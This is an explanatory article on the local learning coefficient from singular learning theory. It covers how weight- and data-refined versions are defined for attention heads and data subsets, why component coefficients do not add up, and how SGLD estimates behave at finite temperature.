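# Refined local learning coefficients for attention heads, layers and subsets of data

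## What does a local learning coefficient measure?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights of a trained neural network. The lower it is, the more the weights can change without harming performance. Researchers interpret the LLC as a measure of the network's complexity. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Refined versions measure this for one part of a network, such as a single attention head in a language model, or for one kind of data.

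### Volume near a trained set of weights

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token (a word or a fragment of a word) that actually comes next. Suppose training has reached a low point of the loss, where the network's d weights form a point w* in d-dimensional space. We can draw a ball around w* small enough that no point inside it has a lower loss than w*. For a tolerance t, vol(t) is the volume of the set of points in this ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than t.

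The set shrinks as t goes to zero, and the LLC measures how quickly. In the simplest case, vol(t) is approximately a constant times t^λ for small t, and the exponent λ is the LLC. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, which ranges over a fixed interval around a low point at w = 0.

| Loss near w = 0 | Weights within tolerance t | Length of that set | Length is multiplied by, when t halves | λ |
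|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −√t to √t | 2√t | 0.71 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | −√t/10 to √t/10 | √t/5 | 0.71 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | −t^(1/4) to t^(1/4) | 2t^(1/4) | 0.84 | 1/4 |
| does not depend on w | the whole interval | constant | 1 | 0 |

The loss 100w² is a hundred times as steep as w², so the range of w that keeps the loss within a given tolerance t is a tenth as wide. The exponent λ is the same for both, because steepness only changes the constant in front of t^λ. For this reason Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against picturing the LLC as the broadness of a basin. The LLC is lower when the loss is degenerate, meaning that in some directions it rises more slowly than a parabola or does not rise at all.

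When the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a different weight, the weights' contributions to λ add. The loss w₁² + w₂² + w₃² has λ = 3/2, while w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. If all d weights are quadratically constrained, the total is d/2, which is the largest possible value, so the LLC is something like half an effective parameter count.

Counting weight by weight fails in a real network because the weights interact. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the loss (u + v)² as an example. Changing either u or v alone raises the loss, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The low-loss set is therefore a strip of width proportional to √t, and λ is 1/2 even though there are two weights. For the product w₁²w₂⁴, the low-loss set is a cross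 with one arm along each axis. The wider arm dominates as t shrinks, and λ is 1/4. At the origin, this function and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ both have second derivatives of zero, but the latter has λ = 1/2, so no measure built from second derivatives at that point can distinguish them.

In general, as t goes to zero, vol(t) approaches c · t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1), where c is a constant and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. The logarithm appears in cases such as w₁²w₂², where m = 2 because the two arms of the cross have the same exponent. It changes too slowly to affect the exponent λ.

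### Bits, and the case for calling it complexity

An equivalent definition compares the volume at two tolerances:

λ = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)], as t → 0.

If vol(t) is proportional to t^λ, halving t multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), and the formula returns λ. Picking out a region that fills a fraction f of a larger one takes −log₂ f bits, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the allowed loss gap is halved. A quadratic direction adds half a bit per halving, a quartic direction adds a quarter of a bit, and an unused direction adds nothing. Measuring a trained network by the bits needed to locate its minimum is an older idea. The raw number of bits depends on the chosen tolerance, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, but the exponent λ does not.

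Sumio Watanabe defined a learning coefficient for a whole model in 2001. His book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) sets out the mathematics, including the proof that the volume obeys a law of this form. In a paper published at AISTATS in 2025, Lau and colleagues restricted the volume to a ball around one minimum, so that the coefficient describes one trained network rather than a class of models. They also supplied a method of estimating it at the scale of modern networks, because nobody can compute such a volume directly in millions of dimensions. In practice, researchers sample weights near w* and record how much the loss increases.

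Watanabe's theory also supplies a statistical reason to treat λ as complexity. Given n data points, Bayesian inference ranks regions of weight space by their free energy, which for the region around w* is approximately

n · L(w*) + λ · log n,

with L(w*) the average loss on the data. The region with the lowest free energy receives most of the posterior probability. The first term rewards fit and the second charges for complexity, and the balance shifts as data accumulate. Take two candidate solutions, of which the second has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 10. The second wins once 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, which happens at about 9,100 data points. Below that number the simpler, less accurate solution is preferable. In ordinary ("regular") statistical models the coefficient of log n is half the number of parameters, whatever the data and whichever minimum one looks at. In a neural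 network it depends on both.

Lau and colleagues argue that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity in deep learning, because engineers can prune a network heavily, or train a much smaller one to imitate it, with little loss of performance. The LLC avoids another weakness of simple counts because it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates near w*, so rewriting a model in different variables does not make it look more complex. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower estimated LLCs and better test accuracy, even though most of the runs ended with a training loss near zero. This correlation across training settings does not establish that a lower LLC causes better accuracy, but it shows that the estimate contains information that the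 training loss doesn't.

### Attention heads, multigrams and ablation

The work on components began with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and each layer adds to these vectors. An attention head is a unit within a layer. At each position, it divides a fixed amount of attention among the current and earlier positions, collects information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. Most transformers also contain MLPs, which process each position separately, but attention-only transformers do not. The label l:h means head h in layer l, with both counted from zero.

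Some heads have attention patterns simple enough to name. A previous-token head attends to the token before the current one, and a current-token head attends to the current token. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A B has occurred once and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability of B. It depends on a previous-token head in a lower layer, which stores at B the information that the preceding token was A. In an example from Hoogland and colleagues, the tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into D, urs and ley. After the induction heads have formed during training, the model predicts the later pieces much better once the name has appeared in the text.

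Other heads store common sequences. A bigram is a frequent pair of tokens. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) uses "multigram" to mean a common sequence of tokens, typically three or four tokens long, that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

Researchers often study what a head does by ablating it. They replace its output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its output on another input, then measure how much the loss rises and on which tokens. Wang and colleagues call a head a multigram head if removing it mainly harms the prediction of multigrams. The label is partly a catch-all, since it covers every head that is not a previous-token, current-token or induction head. In the network they studied, heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, 0:5 is a current-token head,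 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads, and the other eleven are multigram heads.

### The two-layer network and its five stages

That network is very small, with two attention-only layers of eight heads each, vectors of 256 numbers, and 3,355,016 parameters. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from a subset of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They cut the vocabulary to 5,000 tokens to keep the model small, and suspect that this made the early bigram phase more prominent. The choice of architecture follows Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, who found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that transformers learn to use earlier context abruptly, early in training, unless they have only one layer.

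Hoogland and colleagues saved the weights every ten steps and estimated the whole-network LLC at these checkpoints. They smoothed the resulting curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the curve flattened. They did this because the free-energy trade-off above suggests that, if learning moves from one kind of solution to another, the coefficient should change during each move and level off between moves. They looked for what had changed in the model only after drawing the boundaries.

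| Stage | Training steps | Main development | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Bigrams | Predictions come closest to the bigram frequencies of the training text |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Multigrams | Loss on common three- and four-token sequences improves; removing information about token position starts to do harm |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | Two layer-0 heads attend increasingly to the preceding token; the LLC falls |
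| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Two layer-1 heads attend back to earlier occurrences of a repeated token; tokens late in a text become easier to predict relative to early ones |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Convergence | No significant change found |

The correspondence is real but loose. Some layer-0 heads already attend more to the preceding token in LM2, and for the two that end up in the induction circuit, this attention keeps increasing through LM4. The heads that will form this circuit start to exchange information during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs show any sign of it. In a one-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues trained for comparison, the shift from bigrams to longer sequences also occurs at 900 steps, but there it falls on the second boundary of the LLC curve. They did not closely investigate the drop in the coefficient before this shift.

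The boundaries also depend on how much one smooths the curve, how far apart the checkpoints are, and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. With those choices fixed, Hoogland and colleagues recovered LM1 to LM4 in all five training runs that differed only in their random seed, while LM5 split further in three of them. LM3 is the least reliable stage, because Wang and colleagues, who trained three more runs, report that in some runs the whole-network coefficient has no period of decline and LM3 is therefore missing.

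LM3 is also the stage that best shows the limits of a single number. The coefficient falls during this stage even though the network is building previous-token heads, which might be expected to add complexity. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible, but leave the question open. The curve alone cannot identify the cause, because very different changes produce the same drop. λ falls by 1/2 when one weight goes from quadratically constrained to unused, and also when two weights go from quadratic to quartic, wherever in the network they are. Simplification in one head may also hide growing complexity in another.

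The small size of each head makes this worse, because a head could change its role entirely and barely affect the coefficient for the whole network. A head in this network consists of four matrices of 256 × 32 weights, 32,768 in all, which is just under 1% of the parameters. All sixteen heads together hold about 16%, and most of the rest are in the tables that convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into token predictions.

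Wang and colleagues responded by letting only one head's weights vary while freezing the rest, or by changing the text on which they computed the loss. This locates a change but does not identify the computation behind it. Ji and colleagues argue that geometry alone cannot identify that computation, and that doing so requires intervening on the network, for instance by ablating the head and seeing which predictions get worse.

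## How is the coefficient defined for one component or one kind of data?

Wang and colleagues keep the volume definition of the LLC but change which weights may vary and which data are used to compute the loss.

### Freezing the rest of the network

The definition has four steps.

1. Choose a component and let V be its weights. All other weights in the network form U, and the trained weights w* split into u* and v*.
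2. Freeze U at u*. The frozen weights still take part in every prediction, but the loss is now a function of v alone.
3. Choose a data distribution q′, and let ℓ′ be the average loss on data from q′.
4. Draw a ball B around v*, small enough that no v inside it gives a lower loss than v* does. For a tolerance t, measure the volume of the settings in B whose loss is within t of the loss at v*.

In symbols, vol(t; V, q′) is the volume of the set of v in B for which |ℓ′(u*, v) − ℓ′(u*, v*)| < t, and the refined LLC is

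λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2; V, q′) / vol(t; V, q′)], as t → 0.

The ordinary LLC is the case in which V contains every weight and q′ is the training distribution.

| Name | Weights that vary | Data behind the loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | All | Training distribution |
| Weight-refined LLC | One component's | Training distribution |
| Data-refined LLC | All | Another distribution |
| Weight- and data-refined LLC | One component's | Another distribution |

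The component can be a head, an MLP, a whole layer or several heads together. The coefficient can still be interpreted in bits, but the bits now specify only the component's weights, with the rest of the network already known. Wang and colleagues interpret a head's weight-refined LLC as the information the head holds about all the patterns in the training data. With a different data distribution q′, it is the information the head holds about whichever of those patterns occur in q′.

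The coefficient of a component with d weights is at most d/2. A head in the small two-layer network has 32,768 weights, so its coefficient is at most 16,384. It cannot quite reach this bound because its weights can change in some directions without changing any prediction. The query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends, affect predictions only through their product. Multiplying one by an invertible 32 × 32 matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves that product unchanged, which gives 32² = 1,024 such directions. The value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies, give another 1,024. If the matrices have full rank, the coefficient is therefore at most (32,768 − 2,048)/2 = 15,360.

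These free directions exist because both matrices of each pair belong to the same component. If V were the query matrix alone, the key matrix would be frozen and could not change to compensate. The ceiling for each of the four matrices taken separately is 4,096, and these add up to 16,384, which is more than the ceiling for the whole head.

Freezing the other weights also weakens the requirement that the trained weights be a minimum. If w* is a minimum of the full loss, v* is a minimum when only V varies, but v* can be a minimum even when w* is not. For example, varying either weight alone in the function u² + v² − 3uv at the origin gives a parabola, with learning coefficient 1/2. Raising both weights by the same amount lowers the function, so the joint coefficient is undefined there.

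### Why the coefficients do not add up

This table shows the effect of freezing on small losses with known exponents. The first loss has two weights that do not interact, and the last three are from Ji and colleagues. All values are for the origin.

| Loss | First weight varies | Second weight varies | Sum | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
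| u²v² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (x² + y)² | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

If u is frozen at zero, (u + v)² becomes v², which fully constrains v. The same holds for u when v is frozen. When both vary, only their sum is constrained, so adding the two coefficients counts that constraint twice.

The loss u²v² behaves in the opposite way. With either weight frozen at zero, the loss is zero for every value of the other, so both restricted coefficients are 0. When both weights vary, the joint coefficient is 1/2. Ji and colleagues obtain this loss from an output a + b − ab at a = b = 1. Setting either a or b to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the output is 1 − uv, so its squared error is u²v². Each component can replace the other, and the importance of the pair can't be inferred from either restricted coefficient.

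This loss also shows that a component's coefficient can change while its own weights stay the same. At the point u = 1, v = 0, varying v gives the loss v² and a coefficient of 1/2. If training moves u to zero while v stays at 0, the coefficient of v drops to 0. A head's coefficient may therefore change during training because of changes in other parts of the network.

If the loss is (x² + y)², replacing y with the coordinate h = x² + y turns it into h², so the joint coefficient is 1/2. Freezing y at zero leaves x⁴, which has a coefficient of 1/4. Ji and colleagues use this case to warn against computing a component's coefficient from first derivatives at a single point. The derivative of x² + y with respect to x is zero at the origin, so x would appear to be entirely free.

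The LLCs of individual components can add up to more than, less than or exactly their joint LLC, so dividing a head's LLC by the network's does not give the percentage of the complexity located in that head.

### A part can exceed the whole

In every row of the table, the joint coefficient is at least as large as either restricted one. This always holds for complex variables, but network weights are real numbers. Geometers call the learning coefficient the real log canonical threshold. The corresponding threshold for complex functions satisfies a rule called inversion of adjunction, which implies that fixing a variable never raises the threshold. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, reports that the rule can fail for the real version.

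A component can have a larger coefficient than the full model. One example is the loss (y + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)², which has four weights. If all four can vary, the expression in brackets can serve as a coordinate, and the coefficient is 1/2. If the component is the three x weights and y is frozen at zero, the loss becomes the fourth power of the distance from the origin. The set where the loss is below t is then a ball of radius t^(1/4), whose volume is proportional to t^(3/4), so the restricted coefficient is 3/4.

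This happens because squares of real numbers cannot cancel each other. With y frozen, x₁² + x₂² + x₃² is zero only at the origin over the reals, but along a whole surface over the complex numbers. Jaudon calculates a threshold of 3/2 for this sum over the reals and 1 over the complex numbers. Squaring the function to form a loss halves the threshold, so 3/2 becomes the 3/4 above. *On real log canonical thresholds* (Saito, 2007) had already described the difference between real and complex thresholds and shown that the real one can exceed 1.

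Freezing weights removes directions that the loss might constrain, which tends to lower the coefficient. But the frozen weights can no longer compensate for changes in the weights that still vary, which tends to raise it.

The coefficients also depend on how one divides the weights. Writing the loss (u + v)² in terms of the sum s = u + v and the difference d = u − v gives s², so s has coefficient 1/2 and d has coefficient 0, which add up to the joint value. The whole-network LLC is the same in either set of coordinates, but a component's coefficient is invariant only under changes of coordinates within that component.

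### An inequality for quadratic losses

One general relation does hold, for the estimates that researchers compute in place of the limit. They draw random weight settings that favour low loss and stay near the trained weights, then multiply the average rise in loss by a number nβ, the inverse temperature. A second number, the localization strength γ, sets the pull towards the trained weights. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic, with curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on along perpendicular directions. The estimate is then

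½ · Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ).

A direction adds almost 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is large compared with γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if its curvature is comparatively small. As nβ grows with γ fixed, the estimate approaches half the number of curved directions, which is the LLC of a quadratic loss.

Ji and colleagues prove that in this setting the joint estimate for a group of components is at most the sum of the estimates for its members. Let A be the matrix of second derivatives multiplied by nβ/γ, and let Aⱼⱼ be the block that belongs to component j. With I the identity matrix and tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the estimates are

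- joint: ½ · tr[I − (I + A)⁻¹]
- component j alone: ½ · tr[I − (I + Aⱼⱼ)⁻¹].

Up to a factor of γ, the block of (I + A)⁻¹ for component j describes how widely that component's weights spread when all the components can move, and (I + Aⱼⱼ)⁻¹ describes the spread when the other components are frozen. Freezing the others cannot widen the spread, so the joint formula subtracts at least as much for each component, and the inequality follows. The two sides are equal if the components do not interact, meaning that the blocks of A linking different components are zero.

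For (u + v)², the size of the gap depends on the settings:

| nβ/γ | Joint estimate | Sum of separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.499 | 0.995 |

When nβ/γ is low, the estimate is nearly proportional to the sum of the curvatures, which adds up exactly across components. Double counting appears only as nβ/γ grows and the estimate approaches its limit. Estimates that nearly add up are therefore weak evidence that the components are independent, unless nβ/γ is large enough to reveal an overlap.

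This result does not cover the loss u²v², which is not quadratic. For that loss, the joint estimate is positive even though both separate estimates are zero at every temperature. Whether the inequality holds in a real network depends on how close to quadratic the loss is across the region the random draws reach. For the eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found a joint estimate slightly below the sum of the separate estimates.

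### Changing the data can move the minimum

The choice of q′ affects the coefficient because a weight can affect the output on some inputs but not others. Ji and colleagues describe a component whose output is a·m + b·g, where m depends only on the position in the text and g depends on the context. The loss is half the average squared change in this output. On artificial data in which g is always zero, b has no effect on the output and the component's coefficient is 1/2. On richer data, where g varies around an average of zero at each position, the loss also has a quadratic term in b, and the coefficient becomes 1.

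A data-refined LLC should detect this kind of difference. But the definition requires the trained weights to be a minimum of the loss on q′, and training only pushes them towards a minimum on the training distribution. Suppose the training data consist of two texts in equal proportion, and moving a weight w away from 0 changes the loss by w² + w on one text and by w² − w on the other. The average change is w², which is lowest at 0. If q′ contains 60% of the first text and 40% of the second, the average becomes w² + 0.2w, which is lowest at w = −0.1, so no ball around 0 satisfies step 4.

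Applying the formula anyway would give no information about the component. Wherever the loss has a slope, the settings whose loss lies within t of the starting value form a layer with thickness proportional to t, so the exponent is 1 for any network. The usual estimate can also turn negative, because the random draws drift towards settings that fit q′ better than the trained weights do.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, even on the training distribution, they have no clear way to check whether the parameters are at a minimum of the loss, and that checkpoints taken during training are unlikely to be at one. Using a different q′ adds to the displacement from a minimum, by an amount that may vary between components.

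Ji and colleagues avoid this by changing the loss. For each input, they take the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the checkpoint's own next-token predictions to those of the altered network. It is zero when the predictions agree and positive otherwise, so the checkpoint is an exact minimum for any choice of inputs. With this loss, the coefficient instead describes how tightly the network's current predictions, including its mistakes, constrain the weights. It doesn't depend on the actual next tokens in the text. It equals a data-refined LLC for texts in which the network itself generates the next tokens.

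### When two data sets must give the same coefficient

Replacing the loss solves the first difficulty but exposes another. Let K_P and K_Q be the average losses on two distributions P and Q, measured as a rise above the trained value. Ji and colleagues assume that the rise is non-negative on every single input, as it is for their divergence. They also assume a bounded density ratio: no input is more than B times or less than b times as likely under Q as under P, for some positive constants b and B. It follows that

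b · K_P ≤ K_Q ≤ B · K_P.

Any weights with K_P below t/B therefore have K_Q below t, and any weights with K_Q below t have K_P below t/b. So the low-loss volume for Q at tolerance t lies between the volumes for P at t/B and t/b. Dividing t by a constant changes the constant in front of t^λ but not λ, so both distributions have the same coefficient. This holds for the whole network and for each component.

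For example, let P be half prose and half code, and let Q be 5% prose and 95% code, with the texts within each category unchanged. The density ratio is 0.1 for prose and 1.9 for code. Every refined LLC is the same for P and Q, even though Q contains much less prose.

If Q is code only, the lower bound fails because prose has probability zero under Q. The upper bound still holds with B = 2, so under the two assumptions, restricting the data to code that was already in the training mix cannot raise the limiting coefficient above its value on P. Wang and colleagues expect an induction head to have a higher coefficient on code than on the training distribution, since code repeats syntax and variable names. If the assumptions hold, a higher estimate would have to come from the finite temperature at which researchers compute it.

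Both assumptions can fail in practice. The loss of Wang and colleagues compares predictions with the actual next token, and a change in the weights can lower this loss on individual texts. In the two-text example above, the density ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, but the minimum still moves because the change in loss is negative on one text or the other. Ji and colleagues also warn that two data sets can violate the bound on the density ratio even if they concern the same formal language. The argument therefore does not prove that the differences between data sets are purely finite-temperature effects, but it does mean that a difference between two estimates is not by itself evidence of a difference in the exponent.

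At finite temperature, the estimate can be well below the coefficient, as it can for the component with output a·m + b·g. Suppose m² is always 1, and g² is 1 in a fraction ε of contexts and 0 in the rest. The coefficient is 1 for any positive ε. At nβ/γ = 10,000, the estimate is 1.00 if ε is one half, but 0.505 if ε is one in a million, which is close to the 0.5 it would be if g were always 0.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives a more general account of this insensitivity for language data. It decomposes the distribution of token sequences into patterns, called modes, and ranks them by strength. Under assumptions about how the network's gradients respond to weak modes, it proves that LLC estimates barely depend on modes below a certain threshold. An estimate then describes a simplified "effective" distribution that contains only the stronger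 modes, and the inverse temperature controls how weak a mode can be and still affect the estimate. This could also explain why estimates can be reliable when the trained weights are not an exact minimum. The result is less reassuring for a data-refined LLC, because moving from general text to code changes strong modes as well as weak ones.

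## How is the coefficient estimated, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

The random weight settings behind an LLC estimate come from a probability distribution called the localized posterior. If L(w) is the average loss on n data points and w* are the trained weights, its density at w is proportional to

exp{ −nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² }.

Lau and colleagues introduced the second term, which pulls the draws towards w*, as a smooth substitute for the ball in the definition. The estimate is

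λ̂ = nβ · [average of L(w) over the draws − L(w*)].

This returns the exponent of the volume law because, when γ is negligible and vol(t) is proportional to t^λ, the amount of weight space where the loss exceeds its minimum by about t is proportional to t^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by e^(−nβt), so the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ. As nβ grows, the typical excess loss shrinks, and the draws approach the limit t → 0.

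Lau and colleagues derive the same formula from the free energy F, which is approximately n · L(w*) + λ · log n. Solving for λ gives (F − n · L(w*))/log n. F is intractable, but Watanabe proved in 2013 that the posterior average of n · L(w), with β set to 1/log n, matches F to leading order. The estimate is therefore asymptotically unbiased, provided the draws stay in a bounded region. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, acknowledge that the pull towards w* does not strictly satisfy this condition, since it discourages settings far from w* without excluding them.

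### One run, step by step

The standard way to produce the draws is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps with added noise. For a component with weights v and a data distribution q′, a run goes as follows.

1. Load the checkpoint and compute the loss of the trained weights on data from q′.
2. Take a small batch of data from q′ and compute the gradient g of its average loss with respect to v.
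3. Add −(ε/2) · [nβ · g + γ · (v − v*)] + √ε · η to v, where ε is the step size and η is standard normal noise. Leave all other weights alone.
4. Record the loss on the batch and return to step 2 until there are enough draws.
5. Go back to the checkpoint and start another chain with fresh noise.
6. Average the recorded losses over all chains, subtract the loss of the trained weights and multiply by nβ.

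Wang and colleagues call step 3 a projection because they take an SGLD step for the whole network and keep only the part that changes the component. The choice of q′ affects both the gradients used to draw the samples and the losses that are averaged.

Their 2025 ICLR paper used ε = 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, with four chains of 200 draws each and no burn-in (no early draws were discarded). Each step subtracts 0.015 times the gradient, moves the weights a tenth of the way back to their trained values, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. In a direction that does not affect the loss, the draws spread around the trained value with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Whether that is small depends on the size of the weights. Ji and colleagues found that SGLD under standard localization moves each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own magnitude.

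Skipping burn-in does little harm because the pull is strong. The starting point stops affecting the draws within a few dozen steps, and in a nearly flat direction the early draws lower the average over 200 draws by only 2% or 3%.

Each draw takes about as much computation as one training step. Four chains of 200 draws are therefore equivalent to about 800 training steps for one head at one checkpoint, or 12,800 for all sixteen heads. Training the small network took 50,000 steps, so with batches of equal size, estimating the coefficient for every head at only four checkpoints takes about as much computation as the training run. Wang and colleagues used devinterp, a code library from the research organisation Timaeus. Hitchcock and Hoogland used the same library on a four-layer attention-only transformer. Tracking one head's coefficient through training took them about 15 minutes on a TPUv4,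 one of Google's machine-learning chips, and training the network took about an hour.

### A soft count of constrained directions

At finite settings, the estimate can be far from the limit that defines the coefficient. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½μu², where u is the distance from the trained value and μ is the curvature. The localized posterior is then a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβμ + γ). The average rise in loss is μ/2 times this variance, and multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate, ½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ). At Wang and colleagues' settings, this contribution reaches 1/4, half of its true value, at a curvature of 6.7. Ji and colleagues note that the sum of the contributions over all directions is half of what David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters in 1992.

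The table below compares three ways of computing the contribution. In the last column, n is a million data points, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, so nβ is about 72,000. Hitchcock and Hoogland used these settings to test samplers.

| Curvature μ | True coefficient | Exact draws, nβ = 30, γ = 200 | SGLD at the same settings, ε = 0.001 | Exact draws, nβ = 72,000, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.499 |
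| 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 2.3 | 0.500 |

SGLD differs from exact draws because its steps have a finite size. In a direction with curvature μ = 100, the gradient and the pull together multiply the displacement by −0.6 at every step, so the chain keeps overshooting the minimum. The variance is then five times too large, and the direction adds 2.3 to the estimate, although no direction can add more than 0.5 to the true coefficient. Above a curvature of about 127, the overshoot grows with each step, and on an exactly quadratic loss the chain diverges.

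Curvatures of this size do occur, as Wang and colleagues estimate that the largest curvature of the whole-network loss during training is around 5,000. A single head's largest curvature cannot exceed the network's and may be much lower. The loss also stops being quadratic at larger distances, which can keep a chain from diverging. Still, a few sharp directions could inflate a head's estimate, and a smaller step size would reduce the error.

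More data does not bring the estimate closer to the limit if nβ stays at 30. Under Watanabe's rule β = 1/log n, an nβ of 30 corresponds to only about 150 data points. A larger nβ would help, but it would also magnify errors in the measured loss, which are multiplied by nβ. An error of 0.001 in the average loss shifts the estimate by 0.03 when nβ is 30 and by 72 when nβ is 72,000.

A direction in which the loss rises as u⁴ has a true coefficient of 1/4. At Wang and colleagues' settings, it adds only about 0.002 to the estimate, because the draws stay so close to the trained value that the loss hardly changes. The contribution stays small unless the u⁴ term is multiplied by a very large factor.

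The settings also make the estimate depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas the exact coefficient stays the same under a smooth change of coordinates. Suppose a component multiplies two weights v and o, and the loss is 2.5(vo − 1)². At v = o = 1 the curvature in the constrained direction is 10, so the estimate is about 0.30. At v = 3 and o = 1/3 the network makes the same predictions, but the curvature is 46 and the estimate is about 0.44. The value and output matrices of an attention head allow the same kind of rescaling. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) studied the equivalent rescaling in networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Its estimates stayed the same only with suitable preconditioning, meaning different step sizes for different weights.

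### Checkpoints that are not minima

All of this assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum. Suppose instead that the loss is ½(u − b)² and the checkpoint is at u = 0, so that the minimum is a distance b away. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the draws drift towards the minimum, with mean 0.13b and variance 1/230, and the estimate is

0.065 − 3.66b².

The estimate is 0.065 if the checkpoint is at the minimum, 0.029 if b = 0.1, and −0.08 if b = 0.2. It becomes negative at b ≈ 0.13, about twice the standard deviation of the draws.

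A clearly negative estimate shows that the checkpoint is not a minimum of the loss on the chosen data, but the checkpoint may not be a minimum even if the estimate is positive. At b = 0.1 the estimate is positive but less than half its correct value. In a head with thousands of directions, positive contributions from some can easily outweigh negative contributions from others, so the total may look normal.

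If the loss is close to linear over the region the draws reach, the gradient changes the estimate by roughly −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, where g is the gradient of the average loss with respect to the component's weights. At Wang and colleagues' settings this is −4.5‖g‖². One could compute this change for each head at each checkpoint, using enough data to average out the noise between batches. If it is small compared with the differences between the heads' estimates, the gradient is unlikely to explain those differences. The check matters most for data-refined estimates, because a gradient that is close to zero on the training distribution can be much larger on code.

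### Tests on networks with known coefficients

The true coefficient of a transformer is not known, so estimates cannbe checked against it. The first tests, by Lau and colleagues in 2023, recovered known coefficients only for toy models with two parameters. Furman and Lau then ran two larger tests.

In the first experiment, they compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, an older method that computes gradients on the full data set and accepts or rejects each step to correct for the step size. They used a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units and between 100 and 100,000 data points. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates, and SGLD needed much less computation on the larger data sets. This is good evidence that small batches need not bias the result, at least with the very small step size of 0.00001 used for both methods.

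The second test used deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many combinations of matrices give the same product, so the network's minima are degenerate. For networks of up to 100 million parameters, the SGLD estimates agreed with Miki Aoyagi's exact formula for the learning coefficient. However, the formula gives the lowest coefficient among the global minima, while Furman and Lau estimated the coefficient at a randomly chosen one. They expected the two values to be close but did not know that they were.

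Hitchcock and Hoogland closed this gap by constructing minima whose own coefficients they could calculate. Some were "special" points, the most degenerate in the network, and others were "generic" points, which are less degenerate on average. Coefficients are so laborious to calculate at generic points that the networks used for them had at most about 10,000 parameters, while the networks used for special points had up to 100 million. They ran five samplers for 50,000 steps each, discarded the first 90% of the steps, and repeated this for 100 networks in each size class.

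At special points, every sampler had some step size at which its average error was near zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. One is RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and takes smaller steps where gradients are large. This reduces overshooting in sharp directions. A base step size that is too large is also easy to notice with this variant, because the estimates jump to impossible values or the run breaks down, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number.

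The errors also depended on how degenerate the minimum was. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic points but consistently underestimated the coefficient at special ones. The two adaptive samplers systematically overestimated it at generic points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

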